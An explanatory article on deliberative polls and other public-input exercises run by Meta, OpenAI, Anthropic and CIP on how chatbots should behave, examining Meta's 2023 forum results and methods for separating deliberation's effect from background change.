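# Deliberation in public-input experiments on AI model behaviour, 2023–2025

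## Public input on chatbot behaviour and the place of deliberation in it

Between 2023 and 2025, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that develops ways for the public to steer new technology, asked thousands of people how AI chatbots should behave. Some participants read briefing papers, debated with strangers on video calls and questioned experts before giving a final answer. Others wrote short statements and voted on other people's, without any discussion. Both methods produce lists of percentages that look much the same but measure different things, so anyone who runs such an exercise or decides whether to act on one needs to know which method produced the results.

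### Why the companies asked

A language model learns most of its abilities from text, but how it treats users depends heavily on decisions its developer makes afterwards, such as when it refuses a request, whose account of a disputed subject it gives, and whether it presents itself as a friend. After ChatGPT was released to the public in November 2022, a few firms were making such decisions for a very large number of people. The law settles only some of these decisions. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) called for proposals on how to make the rest. In it, seven staff members wrote that no single person, company or country should dictate how AI behaves, and offered ten grants of $100,000 to teams willing to try out a democratic process for deciding this.

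Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced the company's own plan a month later. In *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI*, he argued that most people cannot know what to think about a technology that attracts so much hyperbole, so developers have to involve them while still building the guardrails. CIP teamed up with Anthropic later that year because Anthropic already trained its models on a constitution, a written list of principles, which meant that principles from the public could steer a model fairly directly.

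These are the organisers' own accounts, and a firm that only wanted good publicity would have written much the same. OpenAI itself listed "participation washing", or consulting people for show, among the things that can undermine a democratic process. It also wrote that the experiments would not bind its decisions, at least for now.

OpenAI limited its grants to "model behaviour", meaning what a system says and does when somebody uses it. This leaves out who profits from AI and which jobs AI replaces. OpenAI chose this scope because it could test a result by changing a model to follow the public's rule and comparing it with the unchanged one. One of its sample questions was what an image generator should draw when the user types only "a CEO" or "a nurse". Another was whether an assistant should stay neutral, decline to answer, or give sources when a user asks about a public figure's views.

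Meta put 38 proposals to its October 2023 forum. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) gives the wording of those on users and chatbots. One would let informed users do whatever they like with a chatbot, including having a romantic relationship. A rival proposal would have developers train chatbots to keep to friendly companionship. Three more would let a chatbot draw on past conversations, one without telling the user, one only after telling the user, and one only if the user could also read and delete the history. Another group concerned whether designers should make chatbots as humanlike as possible.

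### Raw, deliberated and counterfactual answers

A polling firm asks Marta, an invented participant, to rate the proposal on romantic relationships from 0 (strongly against) to 10 (strongly in favour). She has used a chatbot twice, for recipes. She thinks adults can do as they please and gives the proposal an 8. Three weeks later she spends a weekend in an online discussion. A man in her group says that his brother talks to a chatbot every night and has stopped seeing his friends. A younger woman answers that her shy cousin practised on one and now goes on dates. In the session with experts, Marta learns that a company can change or withdraw a chatbot's personality overnight. On Sunday evening she answers the same questionnaire and gives the proposal a 4.

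Marta's 8 is raw input, which is an opinion somebody gives before, or without, any organised learning or discussion. Her 4 is deliberated input, because she gave it after receiving information and exchanging reasons with others. These definitions don't imply that the 4 is a better answer. If she had still answered 8 at the end of the weekend, that would also have been deliberated input. Chang and colleagues ask readers to treat Meta's forum this way, and to count an opinion that people still hold after hearing the counter-arguments as a considered judgment.

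Marta's neighbour Luis also answered 8, but he was not invited to deliberate. His counterfactual deliberated preference is the answer he would have given on Sunday evening if he had taken Marta's place. Nobody can observe this preference, but it is usually what an organiser wants to know, because a company writes rules for more people than the few hundred who came.

In *Virtual Democratic Possibilities* (2000), James Fishkin, the political scientist whose method Meta borrowed, called everyday public opinion "debilitated but actual" and considered opinion "deliberative but counterfactual". People do hold the everyday opinions, though usually without having thought about them much, whereas hardly anyone outside the deliberating group holds the considered ones.

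That is also the best argument against giving deliberated input priority. A chatbot's users are mostly people like Luis. A company that adopts the answer Marta gave on Sunday imposes on him a restriction he opposes, because of a conversation he took no part in. Fishkin's *Nation in a Room* discusses the same problem for elected representatives, using an American deliberation from 2003. Beforehand, a majority of the sample wanted to cut foreign aid, and only 19 per cent knew that it took up one per cent of the federal budget or less. Afterwards, 64 per cent knew this, and a majority wanted to increase aid. A representative who follows the first majority is acting on a mistake about the budget. This reply to the objection is strong when raw opinion rests on a factual error, but weaker when it rests on a value, as opinion on whether adults may pursue romance with a chatbot largely does.

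Some critics think deliberation is unnecessary because people already get close to their informed preferences by following simple cues. Fishkin and Luskin (2005), in *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*, call them extenuationists. If these critics are right, Marta's second answer should rarely differ from her first, and an organiser can check that.

Using language models to predict what people would think after deliberating would be cheaper than bringing them together to deliberate. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tested this idea on a South Korean panel that had deliberated in 2017 about two half-built nuclear reactors. For each language model, the study used the panel's first survey to build 498 artificial citizens, who read summaries of both sides' arguments and debated in groups of six. The artificial citizens reproduced neither the real panel's starting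 opinions nor its later changes, so for now, learning what people think after deliberating still requires people to deliberate.

### The deliberative poll

Fishkin first proposed the deliberative poll in the *Atlantic Monthly* in August 1988, according to Participedia, an online encyclopaedia of public participation. He saw three weaknesses in ordinary polls. One opinion among millions changes nothing, so people have little reason to study an issue. Political scientists call this rational ignorance. People also talk about politics mostly with others who agree with them. And respondents dislike saying "I don't know", so some pick an answer more or less at random. Fishkin recalls that when the researcher George Bishop surveyed Americans about the "Public Affairs Act of 1975", they offered opinions on it, though no such act existed. In 2023 a question about whether chatbots should pick up on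 a user's emotional cues was likely to draw some random answers too.

Deliberative polling keeps the pollster's random sample but gives participants time to think. As Fishkin and Luskin describe it, organisers first interview the sample, then invite the same people to a weekend event and send them briefing material with the main arguments on each side. An advisory board has usually checked this material for balance. Participants meet in randomly assigned small groups, where a trained moderator makes sure every major argument is heard. The groups agree on questions and put them to panels of experts who disagree with one another. At the end, participants fill in the original questionnaire again. Meta's forums followed this pattern online, using software as the moderator.

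The results of a deliberation describe its participants. To apply them to the public, the organiser has to infer that the population would reach the same conclusions if it could consider the issue in depth under good conditions. Fishkin (2019), in *Democracy When the People Are Thinking*, calls this the "hypothetical inference" and regards it as both the merit and the vulnerability of the method. It requires that the conditions really were good and that the sample resembles the population in its attitudes as well as in age, sex and schooling. If the people who gave up a weekend to take part were keener on technology to begin with than those who declined, their conclusions are a poor guide to what the others would have concluded.

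An ordinary survey ends after the first questionnaire. A wiki-survey differs from it in another way, because participants vote on short statements and add their own for others to vote on, so the public writes much of the agenda. Polis, the open-source platform that Anthropic and CIP used, works this way and also groups participants by how they vote. In a deliberative poll, the organisers fix the agenda beforehand, which has the drawback that participants cannot vote for a rule the organisers left out. At Meta's 2023 forum, two teams at Meta and the Stanford researchers chose the topics together, according to Democracy Technologies, an online magazine that sent an observer.

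In return, the organisers can compare ratings, since everyone rates the same sentence twice. If someone adds a statement to a wiki-survey on its third day, there is no earlier rating to compare with a later one. A voter who doubts the statement can type a counter-statement but cannot ask the original author for reasons.

### Four requirements for learning what deliberation changed

If an organiser announces that 60 per cent of participants oppose romantic chatbots after discussion, a reader needs a measurement from before the event to tell whether they already opposed them. Fishkin and Luskin put the first interview before the invitation, because people who expect to take part start preparing. Fishkin reports that supporters and opponents in a Danish deliberative poll on the euro spent the weeks before the event learning the facts that suited their own side. A survey on arrival would have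 counted that learning as part of their starting point.

Deliberation also requires a real exchange of reasons. Fishkin and Luskin set five conditions for it: participants back their claims with reasonably accurate facts, meet arguments with counter-arguments, listen civilly, judge arguments on their merits regardless of who makes them, and consider every view held by a significant part of the population. These conditions concern only procedure, so a group that meets them has deliberated even if it ends as divided as it began. In its call, OpenAI added a test of outcome, under which successful deliberation brings more consensus, a deeper understanding of other people's views, or both. A team that follows OpenAI's definition may therefore report a rise in agreement as success, but Fishkin and Luskin would not accept that rise as evidence of deliberation.

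Scheduling time for discussion does not guarantee that participants will discuss. The observer from Democracy Technologies watched participants in one of Meta's groups exchange reasons about the romance proposal. One cited the film *Her*, in which a lonely man falls in love with a voice assistant, and saw no problem as long as users are informed. Another found the idea creepy but added that it might do less harm than prostitution, and several hands went up. But the observer also saw participants who kept their cameras off and contributed nothing, and their second questionnaires would still count as deliberated input.

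After the deliberation, the organiser has to ask the same people the same questions again, individually. A joint verdict from each group hides who changed their mind and encourages doubtful participants to go along with the others.

The last requirement is a control group of people who answer both surveys at the same times as the participants but receive no briefing and join no discussion. If a scandal about a companion chatbot broke between the two surveys, support for romantic chatbots might fall by 12 points among participants and by 5 points in the control group. The briefing and discussion would then account for about 7 of the 12 points. Without a control group, researchers could not separate their effect from that of the scandal. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a study of three online deliberative polls, could not compare participants in one poll with people who had not deliberated because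 that poll had no control group.

Even a design that meets all four requirements measures only the combined effect of the deliberative phase, because participants get the briefing papers, the experts and the discussion, while the control group gets none of them. An organiser cannot tell from the result whether Marta changed her view because of the man with the lonely brother or because of a page in her briefing pack.

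### The exercises side by side

Meta's forums come closest to the full design. Chang and colleagues report that 1,108 people served as controls in the 2023 forum. The next forum, on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf), had 887 participants, according to Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*. A laboratory at Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law (CDDRL) ran that forum, and CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* puts the control group at around 1,000.

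Meta took part in two separate forums in November 2025. One was an industry-wide forum on agents with Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. CDDRL's *People Shaping AI* calls it a deliberative poll, which implies surveys before and after, but neither that piece nor Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* mentions a control group. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports that the other forum, Meta's own on AI glasses, did have a control group.

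The table gives the terms of OpenAI's call for its programme, since each of the ten teams designed its own process. OpenAI required at least 500 participants and a public report by 20 October 2023, and it included deliberative discussion in its definition of a democratic process. It let the teams decide whether to use surveys and control groups. The "alignment assembly" row has no single answer because CIP uses the term for all its public-input processes on AI, and in 2023 it described itself as experimenting with different methods. The Polis exercise with Anthropic was also an alignment assembly, but it has its own row because it produced a constitution on which Anthropic then trained a model.

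| When | Exercise | Participants | Survey before | Exchange of reasons | Survey after | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2023 | CIP's alignment assemblies | Varied | Varied | Varied | Varied | Varied |
| May to October 2023 | OpenAI's grants (terms of the call) | Ten teams, at least 500 people each | Optional | Yes | Optional | Optional |
| 2023 | Anthropic and CIP's Polis exercise | About 1,000 Americans | Votes only, no later survey | No | No | No |
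| 28–29 October 2023 | Meta's forum on chatbots | 1,545 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| October 2024 | Meta's forum on AI agents | 887 in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| November 2025 | Industry-wide forum on AI agents | 503 in India and the United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | None mentioned |
| November 2025 | Meta's forum on AI glasses | 319 in the United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

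## Running Meta's 2023 forum and reading its before-and-after results

Meta ran its forum on chatbots with two partners. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab directed the method and analysed the surveys. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a consultancy that applies research on human behaviour to policy, wrote the educational materials. Meta picked Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, where it has many users. Participants deliberated only with people from their own country, in their own language, so Chang and colleagues ask readers of Stanford's report to treat the forum as four separate deliberations. An average across the four countries would not describe the opinion of any actual public.

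### Recruiting the participants

The polling company YouGov recruited participants from its online panels, whose members have signed up to answer surveys. A textbook deliberative poll uses a random sample instead. YouGov interviewed 16,344 people for the survey before deliberation and asked whether they would like to join a series of online discussions. Of the 5,476 who said yes, the researchers invited 3,974 to the forum and kept the other 1,502 as a control group.

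| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewed | 4,003 | 4,272 | 3,987 | 4,082 | 16,344 |
| Interested | 1,533 | 1,296 | 1,290 | 1,357 | 5,476 |
| Invited to the forum | 1,061 | 1,005 | 940 | 968 | 3,974 |
| Took part | 336 | 402 | 414 | 393 | 1,545 |
| Turnout among those invited | 31.7% | 40.0% | 44.0% | 40.6% | 38.9% |

The organisers aimed for 200 participants per country and got almost twice as many, but the results include fewer than one in ten of the people YouGov interviewed. Nearly all the losses came before the event. Two thirds of those interviewed weren't interested, and about three in five of those invited didn't come. Few people dropped out once the discussions had begun. In *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026) count 1,602 people whom their software assigned to a discussion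 room, only 57 more than Stanford's report includes.

YouGov then weighted the answers, counting some people's more and others' less so that the sample matched the country in age, gender and education (and, in the US, race). The weights can be large. Brazilians with no more than primary schooling make up 7.7 per cent of participants (26 people) in one of Stanford's tables and 21.7 per cent in another, probably because the higher figure includes the weights. If so, each of those 26 people counted almost three times.

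Weighting cannot correct for a characteristic the weights leave out, and interest in AI is an obvious candidate. Eleven months after ChatGPT's release, about 60 per cent of participants in every country had already used it or a similar chatbot. Chang and colleagues nevertheless call the results generalisable to each country's population. In support, they compare the participants' first answers with those of the control group, but everyone in the control group had also said they were interested in joining. A better test would have been to compare participants with the 10,868 people YouGov interviewed who were not interested.

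### The weekend

Participants received a 50-page information pack before the event, according to Democracy Technologies. The pack explained how chatbots work, introduced the topics, and gave background on each proposal with arguments for and against it. An advisory committee checked the materials and supplied many of the experts. During the event, the organisers showed video versions for people who had not read the full pack.

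Each day's session lasted about three hours. One day covered how chatbots should give guidance and advice, and the other covered how they should interact with people. Small groups met first, then a panel of six experts answered questions the groups had chosen.

Stanford's software sorted people into 166 groups of about ten and ran the discussions without a human moderator. Gelauff and colleagues describe how it works. The software places people at random in a room as they arrive until that room is full, so latecomers tend to end up together. A recorded voice introduces a proposal, and the arguments from the briefing appear beside the video. Participants click a button to speak for 45 seconds, joining a visible queue if someone else is talking. After 20 seconds of silence the software prompts the whole group. It also prompts individuals who have not spoken for a while, typically three minutes,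 and some of these prompts quote an argument that the group has hardly discussed. Any participant can call a vote on moving to the next proposal, which passes if more than half of those who respond agree. The software moves a group on anyway once it has overrun its allotted time by a fifth.

The software does not correct false statements. Stanford tells its human moderators not to correct them either, to keep the moderators neutral. As a result, a group may go on believing a confident mistake until an expert contradicts it. The observer from Democracy Technologies noticed that many participants didn't realise they could end their turn early, so groups often sat in silence until the 45 seconds ran out.

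In the last 15 minutes of a discussion, each participant can type a question for the experts. The group ranks the questions, improves the wording of the most popular ones and then ranks them again to choose two.

Stanford scheduled 3.8 hours of small-group discussion per person, in four parts. On the platform's usual settings, each part includes about 5 minutes of instructions and 15 minutes for writing questions for the experts. That leaves about two and a half hours for 38 proposals, or just under four minutes each, enough for five people out of ten to speak once. Many participants got less than that. Gelauff and colleagues count 3,243 hours in the rooms across all 1,602 people, or about two hours each.

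A human moderator might not have changed the results much. Gelauff and colleagues, who built the software, cite a Finnish trial in which researchers randomly assigned people to an in-person group with a human moderator, a video call with a human moderator, or the Stanford platform. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups.

After the last expert session, YouGov sent the second survey to everyone who had attended, including people who had joined only some of the discussions.

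### What moved and what held

Participants rated most proposals from 0 to 10 or answered "don't know". Chang and colleagues report the average rating and the percentages who opposed the proposal, favoured it or placed themselves in the middle. Participants instead picked one of four options for how often a chatbot should remind users that it is a bot. The table shows the percentage in favour before and after the forum, without adjusting for changes in the control group.

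| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations without telling the user | 41.6 → 30.2 | 33.7 → 24.7 | 44.9 → 37.9 | 43.7 → 34.0 |
| Use past conversations if the user knows | 78.0 → 77.6 | 77.0 → 74.4 | 73.1 → 84.4 | 67.2 → 74.5 |
| Remind the user at every reply that it is a bot | 28.0 → 26.5 | 19.9 → 11.6 | 21.6 → 6.4 | 33.6 → 19.1 |
| Design chatbots to be humanlike | 47.5 → 48.2 | 41.9 → 39.6 | 37.7 → 53.7 | 39.4 → 43.4 |
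| Limit chatbots to friendly companionship | 72.5 → 78.2 | 77.7 → 77.8 | 69.5 → 76.6 | 67.6 → 72.8 |
| Let users who know the facts do as they like, including romance | 37.6 → 37.7 | 25.7 → 37.2 | 30.1 → 37.2 | 37.1 → 36.6 |

After the forum, support for using past conversations without telling the user was lower in every country. In Spain and the US, where more people had been in favour than against, more were now against. Among Americans, support fell from 44 to 34 per cent and opposition rose from 36 to 52 per cent.

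However, the wording of a proposal affected support far more than the weekend's deliberation did. In the first survey, 34 per cent of German participants favoured using past conversations if the user does not know about it, and 77 per cent if the user does. In the second survey, the figures were 25 and 74 per cent. The first survey was enough to show that participants strongly disliked secrecy, and deliberation increased that dislike somewhat. Meta writes in *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* that support for open use of past conversations later informed its approach to chatbot memory.

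Support for a reminder at every reply fell, but the results for the other options suggest that people still wanted chatbots to identify themselves, only less often. In Spain, where the fall was steepest, support for periodic reminders rose by 13.6 points, and support for telling users once, when they register, rose by 5.6 points. Support for never telling them fell in all four countries.

Support for humanlike chatbots rose 16 points in Spain, with no similar rise in the other three countries, and Chang and colleagues give no reason for it. The rise did not extend to deception. Before the forum, 67 per cent of Spaniards opposed making chatbots as humanlike as possible even if the user does not know, and 71 per cent opposed it afterwards.

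Large majorities in every country wanted developers to limit chatbots to friendly companionship, both before and after deliberation. The Stanford team counts a stable opinion like this as a considered judgment, just as it does one that changed. That is sound where participants heard the arguments against the limit, but with under four minutes per proposal, some groups cannot have got through many of them. Opinion can also shift while the level of support stays the same. In Germany, support for the limit stayed at 78 per cent, while opposition rose from 4.6 to 9.1 per cent and "don't know" answers fell by half.

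Opinion on romantic relationships with chatbots was more divided than the discussions suggested. BIT analysed a sample of the discussions and concluded that participants in Spain and Brazil "felt strongly against romantic relationships". But in the second survey, 47 per cent of Spaniards and 46 per cent of Brazilians opposed letting users who know the facts pursue such relationships, while 37 per cent in each country were in favour. People who speak up in a discussion may not be typical of survey respondents, so an organiser who summarises transcripts should check the summary against the survey.

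Participants also rated each proposal separately, without having to choose between them. After deliberating, 78 per cent of Brazilian participants wanted to limit chatbots to friendly companionship, and 64 per cent agreed that users should be free to interact with chatbots in any way they desire within the law. Since these figures total 142 per cent, at least 42 per cent must have favoured both. A person can hold both views, for example by wanting a cautious default that users may override, but the survey did not ask about that. A product team that has to write one rule therefore cannot tell from these answers which proposal participants would give up.

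### Reading the percentages

In Spain's result on humanlike chatbots, support rose from 37.7 to 53.7 per cent. Chang and colleagues write that 16 per cent of participants "changed their minds", but the 16-point rise is a net shift, meaning the people who joined the supporters minus those who left. The share who switched could be anywhere from 16 per cent, if no supporters left, to 91 per cent, if all the original supporters left and a completely different 53.7 per cent joined. People may also have switched where the net shift is zero.

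Counting individual changes requires matching each person's first answer with their second. *Beyond Polarization* did something close to this for the 2023 forum. For every possible pair of participants, it checked whether the one who had been more favourable to a proposal was still more favourable afterwards. It used Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that kept their order minus the share that swapped, so it is 1 if no pairs swap and 0 if half do. For the typical question tau was 0.327, which means that about a third of pairs swapped. Individual opinions therefore moved much more than the modest net shifts suggest. Some of this movement is noise, since people rarely give exactly the same rating twice, and 31 per cent of pairs swapped in the control group too.

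Agreement can also rise without anyone giving up an earlier opinion. The forum asked German participants whether chatbots meant for information should prioritise consistent, predictable answers over unpredictable and edgy ones. Agreement rose by 11.8 points, from 63.2 to 75.0 per cent, while "don't know" answers fell by 11.4 points, from 14.1 to 2.7 per cent. The shares who disagreed or chose a middle answer hardly changed. The most likely explanation is that people who had no opinion formed one, mostly in favour. This is opinion formation rather than opinion change, in which someone moves from one view to another.

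Calculating agreement only among people who had an opinion, leaving out the "don't know" answers, separates the two fairly well. In the German case, 63.2 per cent agreed in the first survey and 85.9 per cent had an opinion, so agreement among those with an opinion was 73.6 per cent. In the second survey it was 77.1 per cent, which reduces the rise from 11.8 points to 3.5.

| Country and proposal | In favour, all participants | "Don't know" | In favour, among those with an opinion |
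|---|---|---|---|
| Germany: predictable information chatbots | 63.2 → 75.0 (+11.8) | 14.1 → 2.7 | 73.6 → 77.1 (+3.5) |
| United States: use past conversations if users know and can delete them | 67.3 → 78.0 (+10.7) | 10.6 → 2.5 | 75.3 → 80.0 (+4.7) |
| Germany: let users who know the facts do as they like, including romance | 25.7 → 37.2 (+11.5) | 13.3 → 4.6 | 29.6 → 39.0 (+9.4) |
| Spain: humanlike chatbots | 37.7 → 53.7 (+16.0) | 6.6 → 0.9 | 40.4 → 54.2 (+13.8) |

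Three of these rises are almost the same size in the column for all participants, but after the check, most of the German rise on romance remains and most of the other two disappears. Almost all of Spain's result on humanlike chatbots remains. The check is rough because some people with an opinion in the second survey had none in the first. Tabulating each person's first answer against their second would be better, but it requires the individual answers.

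The forum did help people form opinions, which is arguably one of its main purposes. *Beyond Polarization* found that the share of answers without an opinion fell from 9.2 to 5.9 per cent among participants and stayed at about 8 per cent in the control group. But a company should interpret newly formed opinions differently from changed ones. It has more reason to trust the raw majority if people with no view come to agree with what most others already thought, and less reason if supporters turn into opponents.

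The average rating and the percentage in favour can move in opposite directions, because the percentage depends only on which side of the midpoint people are on, while the average also depends on how strongly they feel. Suppose two people out of ten move from 5 to 6 and two others move from 4 to 0. The share in favour rises by 20 points and the average falls by 0.6. Something like this happened among Americans on humanlike chatbots, where the share in favour rose from 39.4 to 43.4 per cent and the average fell from 5.09 to 4.91. In Germany, the share agreeing that chatbots should be inoffensive by default rose by 4.6 points after the forum, but the share disagreeing rose by 6.9 points, and the average fell from 6.83 to 6.62.

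None of these averages changed by a statistically significant amount, so the safe reading is that opinion in both countries stayed about the same. For proposals with a rating scale, Chang and colleagues tested only the averages for significance. Anyone quoting a percentage from these tables should check whether the average moved in the same direction and whether that change was significant.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses the shifts in average opinion among the forum's 393 American participants, along with those from three other deliberative polls, as a standard for judging how language models influence people. Americans discussed the same proposals with one of six models, and on the forum's questions average opinion tended to move in the same direction as it had at the forum. Hewitt and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' influence is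 broadly healthy. But the American averages are a weak standard, since they moved by more than half a point on the 0–10 scale for only four of the forum's proposals. The averages also don't capture Hewitt and colleagues' finding that opinions became more spread out after people talked to a model, whereas they had drawn closer together after deliberation.

### What participants learned, and Meta's figure of 20.5 per cent

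When Clegg announced the forum, he contrasted it with ordinary user surveys, which poll people who may not know the subject. Both questionnaires therefore included five factual questions about chatbots, all answerable from the briefing pack. Germans, Spaniards and Americans did better on all five the second time, by 3.2 to 20.5 points. Brazilians improved on four and did slightly worse on the question of how chatbots work.

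The largest gain in every country was on the question of what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate, or present made-up information as fact. Correct answers rose from 39.5 to 60.0 per cent in Germany, from 29.1 to 45.5 in Spain, from 34.0 to 49.6 in the US and from 25.3 to 32.7 in Brazil. On questions with a single right answer, "don't know" answers fell as correct answers rose. Chang and colleagues infer that participants were mostly learning something new rather than giving up a false belief.

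Deliberated input is better informed than raw input, but most participants still got basic questions wrong at the end of the forum. In every country, fewer than half could pick the accurate definition of how chatbots work, and only 21 per cent of Spaniards and 24 per cent of Americans knew what kind of data developers train language models on. People who don't know how a chatbot works may struggle to judge proposals about which sources it should draw on, though they can still judge whether it should flirt.

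In April 2024 Jennifer Broxmeyer, Meta's governance director, announced the results in a post titled *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*. She wrote that participants' "perspectives changed" through deliberation by as much as 20.5 per cent on some questions, often towards consensus. That figure exactly matches Germany's gain on the hallucination question, from 39.5 to 60.0 per cent. No opinion in any country's full sample moved that far. The largest shift in opinion was a 16.1-point rise in American opposition to using past conversations in secret, just ahead of Spain's 16.0 on humanlike chatbots. Meta therefore almost certainly presented a gain in knowledge as a change of opinion. It also gave the figure in per cent when it should have used percentage points.

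Few readers would have understood "perspectives" to include knowledge, and people do not move "towards consensus" on what a hallucination is. A charitable reader could still take it that way, since Broxmeyer goes on to write that the process helped participants understand the proposals better.

The same post makes a smaller error in reporting that the deliberations increased agreement with using past conversations as long as people know. Agreement rose in Spain and the US, but it fell slightly in Brazil and by 2.6 points in Germany, where opposition grew from 9.3 to 13.7 per cent. The post's broader claim that majorities in all four countries accept this use is correct.

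### Warmer views of AI and more use of chatbots

Participants were somewhat more favourable to AI after the forum than before it. The share who thought AI has a positive impact rose from 77.6 to 81.7 per cent in Brazil, from 56.4 to 61.0 in Germany, from 65.8 to 74.6 in Spain and from 49.8 to 54.4 in the US. Alice Siu, the Deliberative Democracy Lab's associate director, called the shift especially notable among people who had not known AI before. She took it as evidence of the value of informed discussion in Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI*.

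The other answers only partly support the suspicion that the briefing was one-sided because Meta sells AI products and paid for the event. Agreement that chatbots make people feel less lonely rose by 10.6 points in Spain and 7.6 in Germany, which suits a company that makes chatbots. But agreement that chatbots replicate biases in their training data also rose, by more than 11 points in both Spain and the US, and agreement that they raise concerns about privacy rose by 9.7 points in Germany. A one-sided briefing would be unlikely to have increased agreement with these criticisms.

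The share of participants who had ever used a chatbot also rose between the two surveys, by 12.3 points in Brazil, 11.8 in the US, 9.4 in Spain and 7.3 in Germany. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the deliberations, and being invited to spend a weekend discussing chatbots is a natural reason to try one. But they compared participants with the control group only on the proposals, and many people were trying chatbots for the first time in late 2023 anyway. The extra use also makes the other results harder to interpret, since trying a chatbot may have made some people more relaxed about humanlike ones.

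### Which groups drew closer

Chang and colleagues report that chatbot users and non-users generally moved closer in their views. Non-users began more cautious, particularly about letting chatbots be offensive. Some of them had become users by the end, which may have narrowed the gap. The exceptions concerned offensive answers. In Brazil, non-users withdrew support from letting chatbots give such answers even when users know to expect them, and a slight gap became a large one. In Spain, the gap widened a little.

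Changes in the gap between men's and women's views varied by country and question. Spanish men began about 19 points more favourable than Spanish women to letting users who know the facts pursue romance with a chatbot, but the gap narrowed to 12 points as women moved towards the men's position. On humanlike chatbots, Brazilian men became more favourable (59.9 to 62.7 per cent) and Brazilian women less so (52.7 to 48.8), which almost doubled the gap to 13.9 points. American men and women also moved apart on that question, but their gap of about 20 points on romance did not change.

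Age divided American participants more than anything else. Those under 45 were about 20 to 40 points more favourable than older participants to romantic and other unrestricted uses of chatbots, and deliberation reduced these gaps only slightly. A rule based on the overall American result would therefore suit one age group much better than the other.

The most striking subgroup result comes from Brazil, where 18-to-24-year-olds had been the most supportive of letting chatbots secretly use past conversations. Their support fell by about 30 points, to the level of the over-54s. The group had 52 participants, so the fall represents a net change of about 16 people. Chang and colleagues' finding that young Germans moved away from older Germans on offensive and humanlike chatbots rests on only 28 participants in the same age group.

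Dividing participants by education produces even smaller groups. Chang and colleagues write that Spaniards with no more than primary schooling were 30 to 40 points less favourable to predictable chatbots than other Spaniards, but by their own breakdown of the sample, that group had about four people. The report often calls such differences "significant" without giving a test or the size of the group. Before relying on any of these differences, a reader has to work out the group's size by multiplying its percentage by the number of participants.

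## Separating the effect of deliberation from change that happens anyway

After Meta's 2023 forum, American participants rated the secret use of past conversations almost a point lower than before. The American control group's rating also fell, by more than a third of a point. Chang and colleagues compare the two groups on 36 proposals in each of the four countries, and the control group's average rating changed by a statistically significant amount in 13 of those 144 comparisons. The American control group's average rating for letting a chatbot assistant give answers that some people might find offensive fell from 5.34 to 4.77. American participants' average rating changed by at least that much on only two proposals.

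People who answer a survey twice may change their answers because they have seen news in between or kept thinking about the questions. Survey researchers call the effect of having answered before "panel conditioning". Some of the change is also noise. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI system helped some people reflect before a group discussion. Even in the control condition, individual ratings moved by an average of 0.24 points on a seven-point scale before the discussion began.

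### Subtracting the control group's change

Difference-in-differences removes such movement with two subtractions:

effect = (participants after − participants before) − (control group after − control group before)

Economists use it to study policies they cannot assign at random, such as the expansion of public health insurance in some American states but not others. It rests on the assumption of parallel trends: without the forum, the participants' average would have changed by the same amount as the control group's. If Y⁰ is the rating a person would give without deliberating, and E stands for an average, the assumption is

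E(Y⁰ after − Y⁰ before, participants) = E(Y⁰ after − Y⁰ before, control group)

The left-hand side is unobservable, because the participants did deliberate. The control group's change stands in for it.

*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) explains that the method allows participants and non-participants to start from different levels, as long as the gap between them would have stayed the same over time without deliberation. Keen technology users can therefore be overrepresented among participants without biasing the result, unless their views would have changed faster than everyone else's anyway. *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025) adds the condition that nobody's first answer already reflects the coming deliberation.

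If the assumptions hold, the result is the average effect of deliberation on the people who took part. It does not measure how deliberation would have affected those who declined, so Luis's counterfactual answer remains unknown.

### Three proposals worked through

The table gives average ratings on a scale from 0 to 10. Chang and colleagues calculated the changes before rounding, so some differ by 0.01 from the result of subtracting the rounded averages.

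| Proposal | Participants | Control group | Difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States: use past conversations without telling the user | 5.11 → 4.15 (−0.97) | 5.14 → 4.77 (−0.37) | −0.60, significant |
| Germany: make chatbots as humanlike as possible, even if the user does not know | 2.76 → 2.07 (−0.69) | 3.53 → 3.02 (−0.50) | −0.19, not significant |
| Germany: let people use AI help in their relationships without the other person knowing | 3.16 → 3.04 (−0.12) | 3.88 → 3.31 (−0.57) | +0.45, significant |

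In the American case, the two groups started at almost the same level and both became less favourable. Participants fell by almost a point, but roughly 0.4 points of that would probably have happened without the forum, which leaves about 0.6 points for deliberation. That is still one of the largest effects in the American results.

German participants also turned against humanlike chatbots that don't disclose what they are. Their change was statistically significant on its own (p < 0.001), but the control group moved almost three quarters as far. Chang and colleagues write that disagreement with this proposal increased in all four countries during the deliberations. That is true of the participants, but they moved significantly further than the control group only in Brazil.

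In the last case, German participants' rating of undisclosed AI help in relationships fell slightly. The calculation still gives a significant effect in favour, because the control group's rating fell by more than half a point. Taken literally, this means that the participants' rating would have fallen by as much without the forum. It is at least as likely that the control group's first average was unusually high and its rating then came down. An organiser who published only the last column would suggest that deliberation made Germans more favourable to undisclosed AI help, even though the participants' rating fell.

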